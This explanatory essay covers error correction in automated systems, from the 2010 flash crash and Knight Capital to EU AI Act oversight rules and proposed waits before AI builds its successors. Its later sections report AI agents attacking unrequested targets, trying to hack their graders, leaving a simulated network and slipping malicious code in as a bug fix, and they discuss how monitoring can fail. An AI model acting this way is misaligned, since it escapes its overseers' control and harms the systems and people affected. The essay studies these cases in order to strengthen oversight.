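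The futures pause probably worked better than the firms' own pauses because it stopped everyone at once. When one firm stopped alone, trading continued with one fewer buyer. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) also slowed trading in some shares so that a person could look for more buyers, but other exchanges kept trading automatically. Schapiro reported disagreement about whether slowing trading attracted buyers or sent orders to other exchanges. CME Group (2010), which owns the Chicago exchange, urged all stock markets to adopt brief automatic pauses like its own. It was praising its own system, but the regulators also concluded that pausing a market can be effective.

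By about 3 p.m. most shares were back to normal prices. After the market closed, officials from the exchanges and FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, agreed to cancel every trade made between 2:40 and 3:00 at a price at least 60% above or below the last price before 2:40. With this one decision, they cancelled more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities.

A single threshold is quick to apply but can be harsh. If a share had been worth $40, an investor who sold at $15 got the share back, while one who sold at $17 lost $23. Traders complained to the regulators about the 60% figure and the opaque way the exchanges had chosen it.

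The market had stopped the fall and undone the worst trades long before anyone could fully explain them. Investigators took nearly five months to trace the cause. In a speech published by the SEC, an official explained that they couldn't tell from the price and volume of E-Minis alone that the fund's sale had played a leading role, because half of it took place during the recovery. In 2015, years after the joint report, American prosecutors charged Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader working from London, with manipulation that they said had contributed to the crash.

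### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how it lost over $460 million in one morning. (The trade magazine article Financial Planning's *Schapiro* gives a slightly lower figure, $457.6 million.)

The NYSE was due to start a new programme for small investors' orders on 1 August 2012. To take part, Knight had written new code for its router, a system that splits each customer's order into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. The code was meant to replace Power Peg, an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and it used the same switch. In 2005 Knight had moved the counter that signalled to Power Peg when an order was complete, without testing whether Power Peg still worked.

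A technician then failed to copy the new code to one of the router's eight servers. Nobody checked the installation, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

The first warnings came at 8:01 a.m., before the market opened at 9:30. An internal system sent a group of staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. After trading opened, the eighth server handled 212 customer orders with the old code. Without a working counter, it kept buying and selling shares for orders it had already filled. In about 45 minutes it made 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

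Knight's senior staff saw a large position building up as soon as the market opened. It was in an account with a $2 million limit, but nothing stopped the router when the account exceeded it. The monitoring screen gave no alarm and didn't show the limits, so the person watching had to remember them. The screen also lagged when trading was heavy.

The technology team noticed the problem quickly but left the router trading while they looked for the cause. During the search, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Power Peg was still on those servers too, so they developed the same fault. Knight had given its staff no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system.

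In the model of mistakes before correction, damage is proportional to response time if mistakes occur at a constant rate. Knight lost $460 million in 45 minutes, an average of about $10.2 million a minute.

| Router stopped after | Trades made | Loss | Loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 89,000 | $10 million | $450 million |
| 5 minutes | 444,000 | $51 million | $409 million |
| 45 minutes | 4 million | $460 million | None |

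An early halt would probably have saved more than this. The attempted repair made the problem worse partway through, so the first few minutes probably caused less than a proportional share of the loss. Knight also had to sell the unwanted shares afterwards, and a small holding is usually cheaper to sell than a huge one.

Knight could have used its own $2 million limit on the account to stop the router much sooner. It ended up with unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion, an average of nearly $2.5 million for every second of trading. At that pace, the account would have passed the limit within the first second, when the loss would have been about $140,000.

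Human approval of each customer order would not have helped, because all 212 orders were genuine and a careful reviewer would have approved them. Approving each of the resulting trades was not feasible, because 4 million approvals would take almost 8,900 hours at eight seconds each, the pace of the participants in Yan's experiment.

But one human check might have prevented the disaster. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have revealed the missed server. A second technician would have had to compare eight servers only once, so repeated requests would not have worn down her attention. Human approval is much more practical for a rare step like this than for the millions of automatic steps that follow it.

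### Bands, halts, limits and cancellations

The first new safeguard after the 2010 crash was a five-minute pause in trading of any covered share whose price moved 10% within five minutes. According to an SEC history of the rules, exchanges later replaced the pause with price bands, under the "limit up-limit down" (LULD) plan they filed in April 2011. The bands prevent extreme trades, while the pause took effect only after them. In an example on the plan's website, the bands are set 5% above and below a price of $25, so nobody can buy or sell the share for more than $26.25 or less than $23.75.

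The exchanges move the bands as the market price changes. If the best offer to sell falls to the lower band, or the best offer to buy rises to the upper one, traders have 15 seconds to accept or withdraw those offers. Otherwise the share's main exchange pauses trading for five minutes, and it can extend the pause by another five. The LULD Plan's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) describes the same sequence. Automatic trading reduces the time people have to check their data and think. An automatic five-minute pause can restore some of that time, which the futures market's five-second pause hardly did.

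Separate rules can halt the whole market. Exchanges introduced them after the crash of October 1987, but the Dow Jones index's fall of 9.16% on 6 May 2010 was not large enough to trigger a halt. Regulators later tightened the rules. Under the version in force since 2013, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 normally stops all share trading for 15 minutes, a 13% fall stops it again, and a 20% fall ends trading for the day. The 7% rule halted the market four times in March 2020.

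An automatic halt catches only the kind of trouble its designers chose to measure. These halts respond to prices, and Knight's error showed up mainly as an enormous number of trades. Price pauses did stop trading in some of the affected shares, as Schapiro noted in a statement quoted in CMS's *SEC* (2012). However, only 37 of the 154 stocks had price moves of more than 10% while Knight made up over half of the trading. The NYSE believed its circuit breakers had worked normally, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Glitch prompts NYSE to cancel some trades in six firms' shares* (2012).

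Pre-trade limits are better suited to an error like Knight's. In November 2010, the SEC adopted a rule requiring brokers to block orders that would take them past a preset financial limit, as well as orders that looked mistaken or duplicated. The rule already applied to Knight when its router failed. Knight later paid $12 million to settle what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

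Knight had carried out the required reviews, but poorly. Its compliance staff mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. They didn't ask what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The rule also required the chief executive to certify every year that the controls complied. He certified only that Knight had "processes" to comply, and didn't notice that this wasn't what the rule required. Eight senior employees had already signed similar wording. A working limit on one account would have protected Knight better than these signatures did, because it would have stopped the router.

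Exchanges also rewrote the rules for cancelling trades. In September 2010 the SEC approved standards meant to "curtail discretion", in the words of a Federal Register notice (2012). Exchanges would apply a threshold known in advance instead of negotiating one after a crash. For an event affecting 20 or more stocks, the threshold was 30%.

The NYSE found irregular trading in 148 stocks on the morning of Knight's failure, but it cancelled trades in only six, where prices had moved at least 30% from the opening. This left Knight with most of its losses. Knight wanted to cancel more trades, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in Better Markets' *Please Tell the Regulators That There Was A Wall St Created Financial* (2012). The SEC refused to go beyond the rules. In a Traders Magazine interview published by Financial Planning, Schapiro said there was no good reason to "socialize the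 losses" from one firm's mistakes. Knight's shareholders lost 70% of their equity, and other firms had to rescue the company.

Regulators could probably have undone much more of the damage by cancelling more trades, but that would have moved the loss to people who had done nothing wrong and had sold shares to Knight at ordinary prices. It would also have given other brokers less reason to check their own software. Whether an action is reversed can depend on who deserves to bear the loss as well as on what is technically possible.

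Cancellation has since become a last resort. A change described in the Federal Register (2022) made the cancellation rules permanent but narrowed them, because price bands already prevent most trades that would need cancelling. Under rule text published by the SEC, exchanges now review trades made during normal hours only in listed cases, such as when the bands were unavailable. In May 2026 the exchanges proposed extending this approach to overnight trading with temporary bands. According to the LULD Plan's submission, these would start from limits 20% above and below two reference prices. The exchanges wanted the bands as a precaution before some of their members began trading overnight.

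### Correction without approving each trade

This history seriously challenges the argument that correcting errors depends on people making the decisions. Nobody approved the individual trades in 2010, but prices recovered within about half an hour of the start of the fund's sale, and the exchanges cancelled the worst trades after the close. Michigan's caseworkers and Britain's juries did take part in individual decisions, yet the errors in those cases lasted for years. At Knight, the people who could intervene acted more slowly than a simple automatic limit would have, and one of their interventions made things worse.

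People still chose the thresholds and decided what to do when they failed. They also changed the rules in response to experience, moving from pauses to price bands and then to fewer cancellations. This is close to the piecemeal reform that Popper recommended. It preserves human control over the system without requiring a person to approve each action, so it supports part of the argument's aim but not the preference for assistants.

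Defenders of human approval can reply that errors in share trading are unusually easy to correct. Exchanges record the time, price and parties of every trade, and their rules bind both the buyer's broker and the seller's. In 2010, shares and money changed hands three business days after a trade (one business day since 2024), so exchanges could cancel a trade the same evening, before anyone had paid. Cancelling a trade also leaves little to settle except money that one party may owe another.

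Few other settings have all of this. A company can keep complete records of what an agent does on its own computers and restore its files from backups, but it has no such authority over outsiders. The AI Security Institute had a full transcript of the messages its agents sent, but it couldn't make the recipients forget them.

Records and authority aren't enough to correct errors either. Michigan's unemployment agency had files on every claimant and the power to return their money, but it was judging its own mistakes and had no threshold that forced it to stop. An exchange, by contrast, usually decides between two other parties, under a rule they accepted before the dispute.

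Even in share trading, undoing one trade can cause losses on another that depended on it. Suppose shares normally worth $40 fall to $10 in a crash, and a firm buys 1,000 of them and sells them a minute later at $35. Under the 60% rule, the exchange cancels the purchase but not the sale, so the firm has to supply 1,000 shares it doesn't own. If it buys them at $40, it loses $5,000 instead of making $25,000. Some firms stopped trading in 2010 partly because they feared this, so the possibility of cancellation made the shortage of buyers worse. Clear thresholds reduce that fear, but a firm can still lose money when the exchange cancels only one of two linked trades.

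Automatic limits are easier to copy than cancellations, because a company can impose them on its own agents without anyone else's consent. It could cap how much money an agent spends or how many files it deletes in a minute. Such a cap might well have stopped the agent at Anthropic that began shutting down processes across two thousand computing units. It would have been much less useful against the agents in the British government test, which took only 19 unsanctioned actions. Those actions were harmful because of their content, so a limit on their number would have let them through.

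## The European Union's legal duty of human oversight

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, will require human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, credit scoring, education and medicine. The EU has tried to act earlier than American regulators did with automated trading, where they wrote many of their rules after a crash showed what was missing. Once the oversight requirement applies, an inspector visiting a bank will need a way to tell whether its overseers catch the AI system's errors.

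### What overseers must be able to do

The requirement is in Article 14, and the European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text as amended in July 2026. Oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The people who do it must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to notice malfunctions
- remain aware that they may rely on its output too much (automation bias)
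- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the output, or override or reverse it
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt.

These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate", and the oversight measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which it is used. So Article 14 doesn't generally require a human in the loop, and a human on the loop may be enough.

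The exception is remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on camera with a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The Act's preamble justifies this by the serious consequences of a wrong match, in a passage reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

How much the second person helps depends on how many false matches each person catches. If each rejected 60% of false matches, and they judged independently, 16% would get past both (0.4 × 0.4). If each caught only 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did with dangerous commands, about 75% would get past both. The two-person rule doesn't apply to police, migration, border or asylum authorities where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A false match in these settings can lead to an arrest or a deportation.

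The listed abilities help more with noticing and stopping mistakes than with repairing them. An overseer can reverse a hiring system's rejection, but that does little for the applicant if the employer has already filled the job. The warning about automation bias is also a weak protection, since wrong suggestions misled even doctors who had taken a course on AI.

### Who bears the duties, and from when

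The Act divides responsibility for human oversight between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The provider must also build in whatever safeguards are technically feasible, or specify measures for the deployer to carry out.

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the duties of deployers, such as banks and employers. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system and, if they have reason to think it presents a risk, tell the provider and the authorities and suspend its use. Knight Capital had no such instruction for its faulty router. But the article does not specify how many errors or complaints make suspension compulsory, so an organisation that doubts its critics can keep using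 the system, as Michigan's agency did.

Deployers must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose calls for it. Some mistakes take longer than six months to appear or be reviewed. Michigan took about ten months to review one claimant's protest, and an interval cancer can take two years to appear.

Neither article places a duty on the overseer. If she misses an error, the company is accountable to the regulator, but the articles don't prohibit the company from disciplining her.

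None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products, such as medical devices. The first group would otherwise have had to comply from August 2026. The stated reasons were that technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up supervisory authorities.

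Many systems will be exempt for longer, because a design already on the market when the duty takes effect for it is not covered until it changes significantly. Until then, the provider can keep selling identical copies. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed, but a private employer could use an old hiring system for years without the oversight required for a new one. The exemption also gives providers a reason not to change an old design significantly, even where the change would make it safer.

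The amendment loosened two other rules. The Commission can now limit how Article 14 applies to some AI in regulated products, if other product law gives equal protection. Companies no longer have to ensure that their staff know enough about AI. They must take measures to help staff learn, but don't have to guarantee any particular level of knowledge. The separate requirement to train overseers remains.

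### The right against purely automated decisions

Europeans also have an older protection under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions for contracts, decisions authorised by law and explicit consent. Even then, people can generally give their side, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene.

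The word "solely" seemed to let an organisation avoid the rule by having an employee sign each decision and then claiming that a person had made it. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice partly closed this loophole in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay. A bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA sent it a poor score for the applicant. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision.

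The court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to lend. Otherwise, the court reasoned, SCHUFA could refuse to explain the score because it hadn't made the decision, and the bank couldn't explain it because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it. *Better together*, an article on oversight and fairness in the AI Act, cites the ruling as one of two that linked fairness to human intervention.

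The ruling matters for rubber-stamp approval because the court considered how much the score determined the outcome, as well as whether a person had taken part. But the court gave no figure for "strongly", and a score can strongly influence a loan officer who still reviews each application carefully. As with Claude Code's permission prompts, a high rate of agreement doesn't show whether the loan officer read the files.

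### Ben Green's objection

Ben Green, a researcher on government algorithms, thinks rules like these can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies and compared what the policies require of people with research on how people use algorithmic advice. He concluded that people mostly can't meet these requirements. They often fail to recognise bad advice, and when they override a system, they often make the decision worse.

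On his account, the policies then legitimise flawed systems. When an algorithm is too unreliable or too controversial to decide by itself, adding a human overseer makes it seem acceptable, so the agency puts it into use without fixing its faults. If someone is harmed, the agency and the vendor can blame the employee who had the final say. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because the person absorbs the blame as the front of a car absorbs the force of a collision.

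The AI Act partly answers this objection by placing its duties on companies and by separately requiring accuracy and data quality. Oversight is meant to address the risks that remain. Green's first point still holds, because a system can formally meet the requirements while its overseers catch very few of its errors.

Green would reverse the order. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that people can oversee it in the way proposed. The public would then review the case, and the agency could go ahead only with approval. This would move the main safeguard from the individual employee to the institution.

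Green's proposal would hold new systems to a test that the existing way of deciding rarely has to pass. If caseworkers make more mistakes than a new system with weak oversight would, waiting for proof prolongs the caseworkers' mistakes. An agency could address this by testing both arrangements on the same cases. Proof can also take a long time (the Swedish breast-screening trial took almost five years), and it may be out of date once the provider updates the system. The proposal is therefore most practical where a test takes weeks.

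### What a person in the loop is for

Catching errors is only one reason to involve a person. *Humans in the Loop*, a study by the American law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), distinguishes nine roles a person can have. The examples below involve a person working with a system that screens loan applications.

| Role | Example |
|---|---|
| Corrective | She fixes a wrong income figure, allows for unusual circumstances or counteracts a bias |
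| Resilience | She takes over when the system fails |
| Justificatory | She gives reasons for a refusal |
| Dignitary | She hears the applicant, who doesn't want a machine to judge him |
| Accountability | She is the one who answers for the decision |
| Stand-in | Her presence shows that the bank has done something about the risks |
| Friction | She slows the process down |
| "Warm body" | The bank keeps her on to preserve a job |
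| Interface | She helps applicants to use the system |

The same person can succeed in one role and fail in another. An official who listens politely but confirms the computer's mistaken refusal may satisfy an applicant's wish to be heard without correcting the error. Roles can also conflict, as when someone whose job is to slow the process down is pressed by her manager to process more files. The most troubling combination is the one Green describes, in which a person is accountable for errors she has no real chance of correcting.

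Crootof and colleagues call lawmakers' usual mistake the "MABA-MABA trap", after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Lawmakers notice that an algorithm handles unusual cases badly, know that people handle them well, and add a person, expecting the strengths of both. But the combination has its own weaknesses, such as reviewers who stop paying attention. Crootof and colleagues argue that lawmakers should specify the person's role and then regulate the whole system of people and machines, as they already do for railways and nuclear reactors. They cite the 2021 draft of the AI Act as an example of what to avoid.

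The three professors disagree about whether people or algorithms generally decide better, so their advice doesn't depend on the answer. Applied to the final Act, their advice suggests that a provider should state what its overseer is there to catch. Article 14 names the broad risks, but someone checking for wrong income figures needs different information from someone checking for discrimination.

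### An experiment with 1,411 professionals

The European Commission's research service, the Joint Research Centre, tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) first had 528 people in Italy and Germany act as applicants, who did as many sums as they could in five minutes. The applicants also received a loan of 100 points, which grew to 300, and chose how much to repay.

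The researchers used the results to train two AI advisers. The "generic" one used gender and nationality, and it favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The "fair" one ignored both. A total of 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. The recruiters earned more if the person they hired had done more sums, and the bankers earned more if their borrower had repaid more. The researchers randomly assigned 460 of the professionals to get no advice, 474 to get the fair adviser and 477 to get the generic one. They told those with an adviser which kind it was, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

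The warning made no detectable difference, as people followed the two advisers equally often. Even when the adviser rated one applicant far above the other, people chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Because they relied so little on either adviser, any effect of the warning would have been hard to detect.

The advice still shifted the pattern of choices. Without AI, the professionals somewhat favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair adviser and turned into a bias against women with the generic one. The generic adviser also moved choices against Italians. The full report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), reports that this last effect was larger among Italian professionals, who had shown no such bias when they decided alone. German professionals still favoured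 Germans even with the fair adviser.

So the overseers let some of the machine's bias through and added some of their own. They also gained nothing in accuracy:

| | Repaid per 100 points lent | Sums done by the person hired |
|---|---|---|
| Choices without AI | 109.1 | 59.1 |
| Choices with the fair adviser | 107.2 | 59.9 |
| What the fair adviser recommended | 114.9 | 61.2 |
| Choices with the generic adviser | 109.8 | 59.9 |
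| What the generic adviser recommended | 119.8 | 64.8 |

The advisers' lead is probably exaggerated, because they were trained on these same 528 applicants and the researchers did not test them on new ones. The professionals did no better than random selection, but this may reflect the difficulty of the task as much as their skill, since a person's age and income reveal little about how fast they can add. The professionals also stood to earn only a few euros and never learned how their choices had turned out.

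Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the main problem was algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. Article 14 mentions only automation bias. A company that trains its overseers to be more suspicious of its AI system could therefore make things worse if the system is fairer than they are.

Participants also rated the two advisers as equally fair, although they knew that one used gender and nationality. Those who said they had relied on the AI did not follow it more than the others did. So an overseer's signed statement that she understands the system's limits and uses her own judgment is poor evidence that she does either. The 13 participants interviewed tended to put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness, and wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

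### Graduated oversight of agents

The professionals had to make only 12 choices, whereas an agent may take hundreds of steps in a session. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) list ten principles for managing such agents in a companion report to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities by more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Human oversight comes last, after measures such as restricting what an agent can access, keeping records that auditors can check and making sure people can interrupt it.

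Under this principle, people oversee a system more closely when more is at stake. An AI recruitment agent might sort applications on its own, since anyone can sort them again. It might send interview invitations while an employee watches and can recall them, but need the employee's approval before rejecting anyone. Article 14 similarly ties oversight to a system's risks and autonomy.

Somebody has to assign the grades in advance, though, and some harmful actions look routine. The malicious code in the British government test was presented as an ordinary bug fix, which many schemes would put in a low grade. Sorting can also be the most important step. If the recruitment agent ranks 500 applications and an employee reads only the top 20, the agent has in effect rejected 480 people without asking for approval. The SCHUFA ruling suggests that a court might also treat the ranking as a rejection.

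Bengio and colleagues note that the evidence for the ten principles varies a lot in maturity. They also report that leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, so the people in charge may struggle to verify that oversight. If software selects which actions a person reviews, someone needs to test that selection as well as the person's decisions.

### Evidence a regulator could demand

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe two ways to check whether a company complies. An auditor with a checklist would ask whether the overseer has had training, has been told about automation bias and has a stop button. This is cheap, but having a stop button doesn't ensure that people use it when they should. Anthropic's testers could refuse any command with a click and still approved most of the dangerous ones.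 The other way is to measure whether overseers detect wrong outputs and override them. That takes expertise and money, and the results may not carry over to another workplace. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two by adding a test where the checklist leaves doubt.

Planting errors is a fairly cheap way to test overseers. Airports already do this with software that inserts the image of a weapon into the X-ray of a real bag and records whether the screener notices. A regulator could have a bank add invented applications that carry wrong recommendations to an overseer's normal work, and require the overseer to catch a minimum share of them.

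The number of planted errors needed depends on the standard. An overseer whose true catch rate is *c* has a *c*ⁿ chance of catching all *n* planted errors. To be 95% confident that her rate is above the standard, the regulator needs to plant enough errors that someone exactly at the standard would do as well as she did no more than 5% of the time.

| Standard for the catch rate | Planted errors needed if she misses none | If she misses one |
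|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 8 |
| 80% | 14 | 22 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |

The planted errors have to be rare, because an overseer who encounters one in every third file will look harder than usual. If one file in 50 contains a planted error, 22 errors require 1,100 files, or 22 working days for an overseer who reads 50 a day. Ten overseers together could finish in just over two days, but their employer would then know only how often the office misses errors on average, not which overseers miss them.

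The share of errors that overseers catch isn't enough to judge oversight, since an overseer who rejects everything catches every error. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, people went against the AI's strongest advice about 45% of the time. Someone who rejected advice at random at that rate would catch about 45% of planted errors but also reject about 45% of the good advice. A regulator therefore also needs to know how often overseers reject correct outputs. Good overseers reject wrong outputs much more often than correct ones.

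A test can also be too easy if the planted mistake is visible in the file, because the test then doesn't show whether overseers look for information elsewhere, such as the employers' evidence that decided some of Michigan's appeals. To check this, the test could include an invented applicant who answers the phone and can explain a discrepancy. The invented cases must be easy to withdraw, so that a missed error never affects a real person.

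Discrimination is harder to plant, because a single rejection seldom reveals it. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) points out that EU law has relied more on context and judges' intuition than on statistics to identify discrimination. This makes it hard to tell whether an overseer has given in to automation bias when there is no agreed right answer. The Joint Research Centre's design can avoid part of this problem. A tester can give two similar groups of overseers the same applicants, where one group gets advice from a biased system and the other from a fair one. If oversight removes the machine's bias, both groups should select about the same share of women.

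A small employer could not run such an experiment, but a provider could run it once with overseers from many of its customers and repeat it after major updates. Each deployer could then use a few planted errors to check its own staff. This would fit the Act's division of duties. It is less clear whether a regulator could insist on it, because Article 14 requires that people can oversee a system "effectively" but mostly lists what they must be able to do and doesn't set how often they must succeed. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could pass as compliant. European and international bodies were still drafting those standards when the paper was written, and the postponement gives them time to include a measured catch rate.

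## Proposed waiting periods before AI helps build its successor

The EU postponed its oversight duties for hiring and credit systems by 16 months. AI models will change a great deal in that time, partly because companies now use them to build their successors. If a new model has a dangerous fault, its developer or a government has to find it and restrict the model before researchers use it to build a stronger one. A faulty model might write its successor's training code or grade the successor's answers, and people would then have to look for the fault in both the original and the more capable model. In 2026 people at the leading AI companies proposed ways to gain time. The most specific proposal is a compulsory wait before a new model helps build its successor.

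### How much AI research AI does

Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, according to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. AI "leads" a task when it does most of the work from a high-level instruction and people only supervise, which puts them "on the loop" rather than "in the loop". Claude was at least a collaborator on more than 90% of the measured work, but did none of it fully autonomously.

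Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into categories, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the level. The two models may share a tendency to overrate AI's part. Still, generous grading can hardly explain a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months if Anthropic graded both months the same way.

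METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, examined the same question from inside the company. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (the plausible range is 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. Outsiders can't check these findings very well. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers.

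METR also tracks the "time horizon" of public models, which is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and up to 27 hours by November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues estimate that it doubles about every 3.6 months (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026).

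The doubling time of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons. ErnestScribbler reanalysed the data in several ways and found that the doubling time never moved by more than 10%, while a systematic error in the estimates of how long tasks take humans could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 (*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, 2026). Work inside companies is also messier than METR's tasks. According to Naam, estimates extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times as long as the tasks that AI reliably completes inside OpenAI, and 41 times as long as those inside Google (*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, 2026). Models do worst where success is a matter of judgment. METR asked them to design new tests for AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America (*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable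 Tasks*, 2026). People therefore still can't hand some AI research over to AI, though the amount probably shrinks each month.

### The open letter and Amodei's plan

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other AI companies published the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), as Stan (2026) reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. They warned that AI capabilities could grow faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems. They wrote that society may need "the option to buy time", but that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown, but did not ask for the slowdown itself. This is close to Collingridge's advice to keep future options open.

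Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the letter and went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of agents at OpenAI had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the software that graded them. He thought calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He argued that an extra year or two of safety research could now greatly reduce the risk.

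In November, Amodei outlined a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Frontier developers would have to assess a new model's risks whenever they began training it or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the model, and independent evaluators would work inside the company with roughly the access of an employee. The government could block a model's training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable. Amodei also proposed a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before anyone could use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. A qualified agency could extend this period substantially.

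Anthropic is trying a 14-day waiting period during which its staff won't use a new frontier model for research on making models more capable, but may use it for safety and security work, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that Amodei describes the wait as an experiment and may extend it. Separately, Anthropic has postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January.

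How a waiting period ends matters as much as its length. Anthropic's wait ends after 14 days, and research resumes even if evaluators haven't finished checking the model. This puts people on the loop, whereas they would be in the loop if research could resume only after an evaluator approved the model. Amodei's plan is between the two, because the wait has a fixed length but the government could use that time to decide whether to block the model.

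### What a wait means at METR's rate

A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, so over a wait of *d* days

growth in task length = 2^(*d*/110)

| Wait | Growth in task length | A horizon of 27 hours becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 1.09 times | 30 hours |
| 60 days | 1.5 times | 39 hours |
| 90 days | 1.8 times | 48 hours |

If progress continued at its present pace, a company with a 90-day wait might have a model that can do 48-hour tasks while its researchers were still using a 27-hour model to build the next one. The wait should slow progress, so the real gap would probably be smaller. A 10% error in the doubling time would make little difference, since the length of tasks models can do would then grow by a factor of 1.4 to 1.9 over waits of 60 to 90 days.

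Institutions respond slowly compared with this growth. By the same formula, task length would more than double in the 125 days between the open letter and Amodei's outline of a law, and, if the trend held, would grow about 22-fold over the EU's 16-month postponement. In an earlier essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. Letting an agency lengthen the wait is a sensible answer to this slowness, because the agency could respond to a dangerous model without waiting for a new law.

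### Errors that testing can find in time

Fourteen days is long enough to find faults that show up often in tests. The AI Security Institute needed about three days and 122 attempts to discover that agents were leaving its simulated network. Evaluators could run similar tests within two weeks to see whether a new model cheats on its grading or attacks systems outside its task. With 60 to 90 days, the developer could also try a repair and let outsiders repeat the tests. But tests take longer as models improve. For example, METR compares models with skilled people doing the same tasks, and timing a person on a week-long task takes a week.

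Rare faults are much harder to find. Suppose a model does something destructive in one session out of 100,000. Evaluators who ran 10,000 sessions would have less than a 10% chance of seeing it, and would need about 300,000 sessions for a 95% chance. If customers then ran a million sessions a day, it would happen about ten times a day.

Some errors become visible only when researchers compare many sessions, as the agent's influence on Anthropic's analysts did. Loss of skill takes months or years to appear. Some faults in ordinary software, like the Linux kernel bugs that went unnoticed for years, come to light only when somebody happens to use the software in a way that triggers them. A 90-day wait would end long before people discovered most errors of these kinds.

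A longer wait would reveal these faults only if many people used the model in the meantime. As Amodei words the proposal, the wait covers research on future models, so a company could sell a new model while its own researchers waited, if the other rules allowed it. Customers would use the model in more situations than any test could cover, but they would also be exposed to its faults. Anthropic has paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Releasing a model to a limited group during the wait might be a reasonable compromise, because the developer could withdraw it after the first serious failure.

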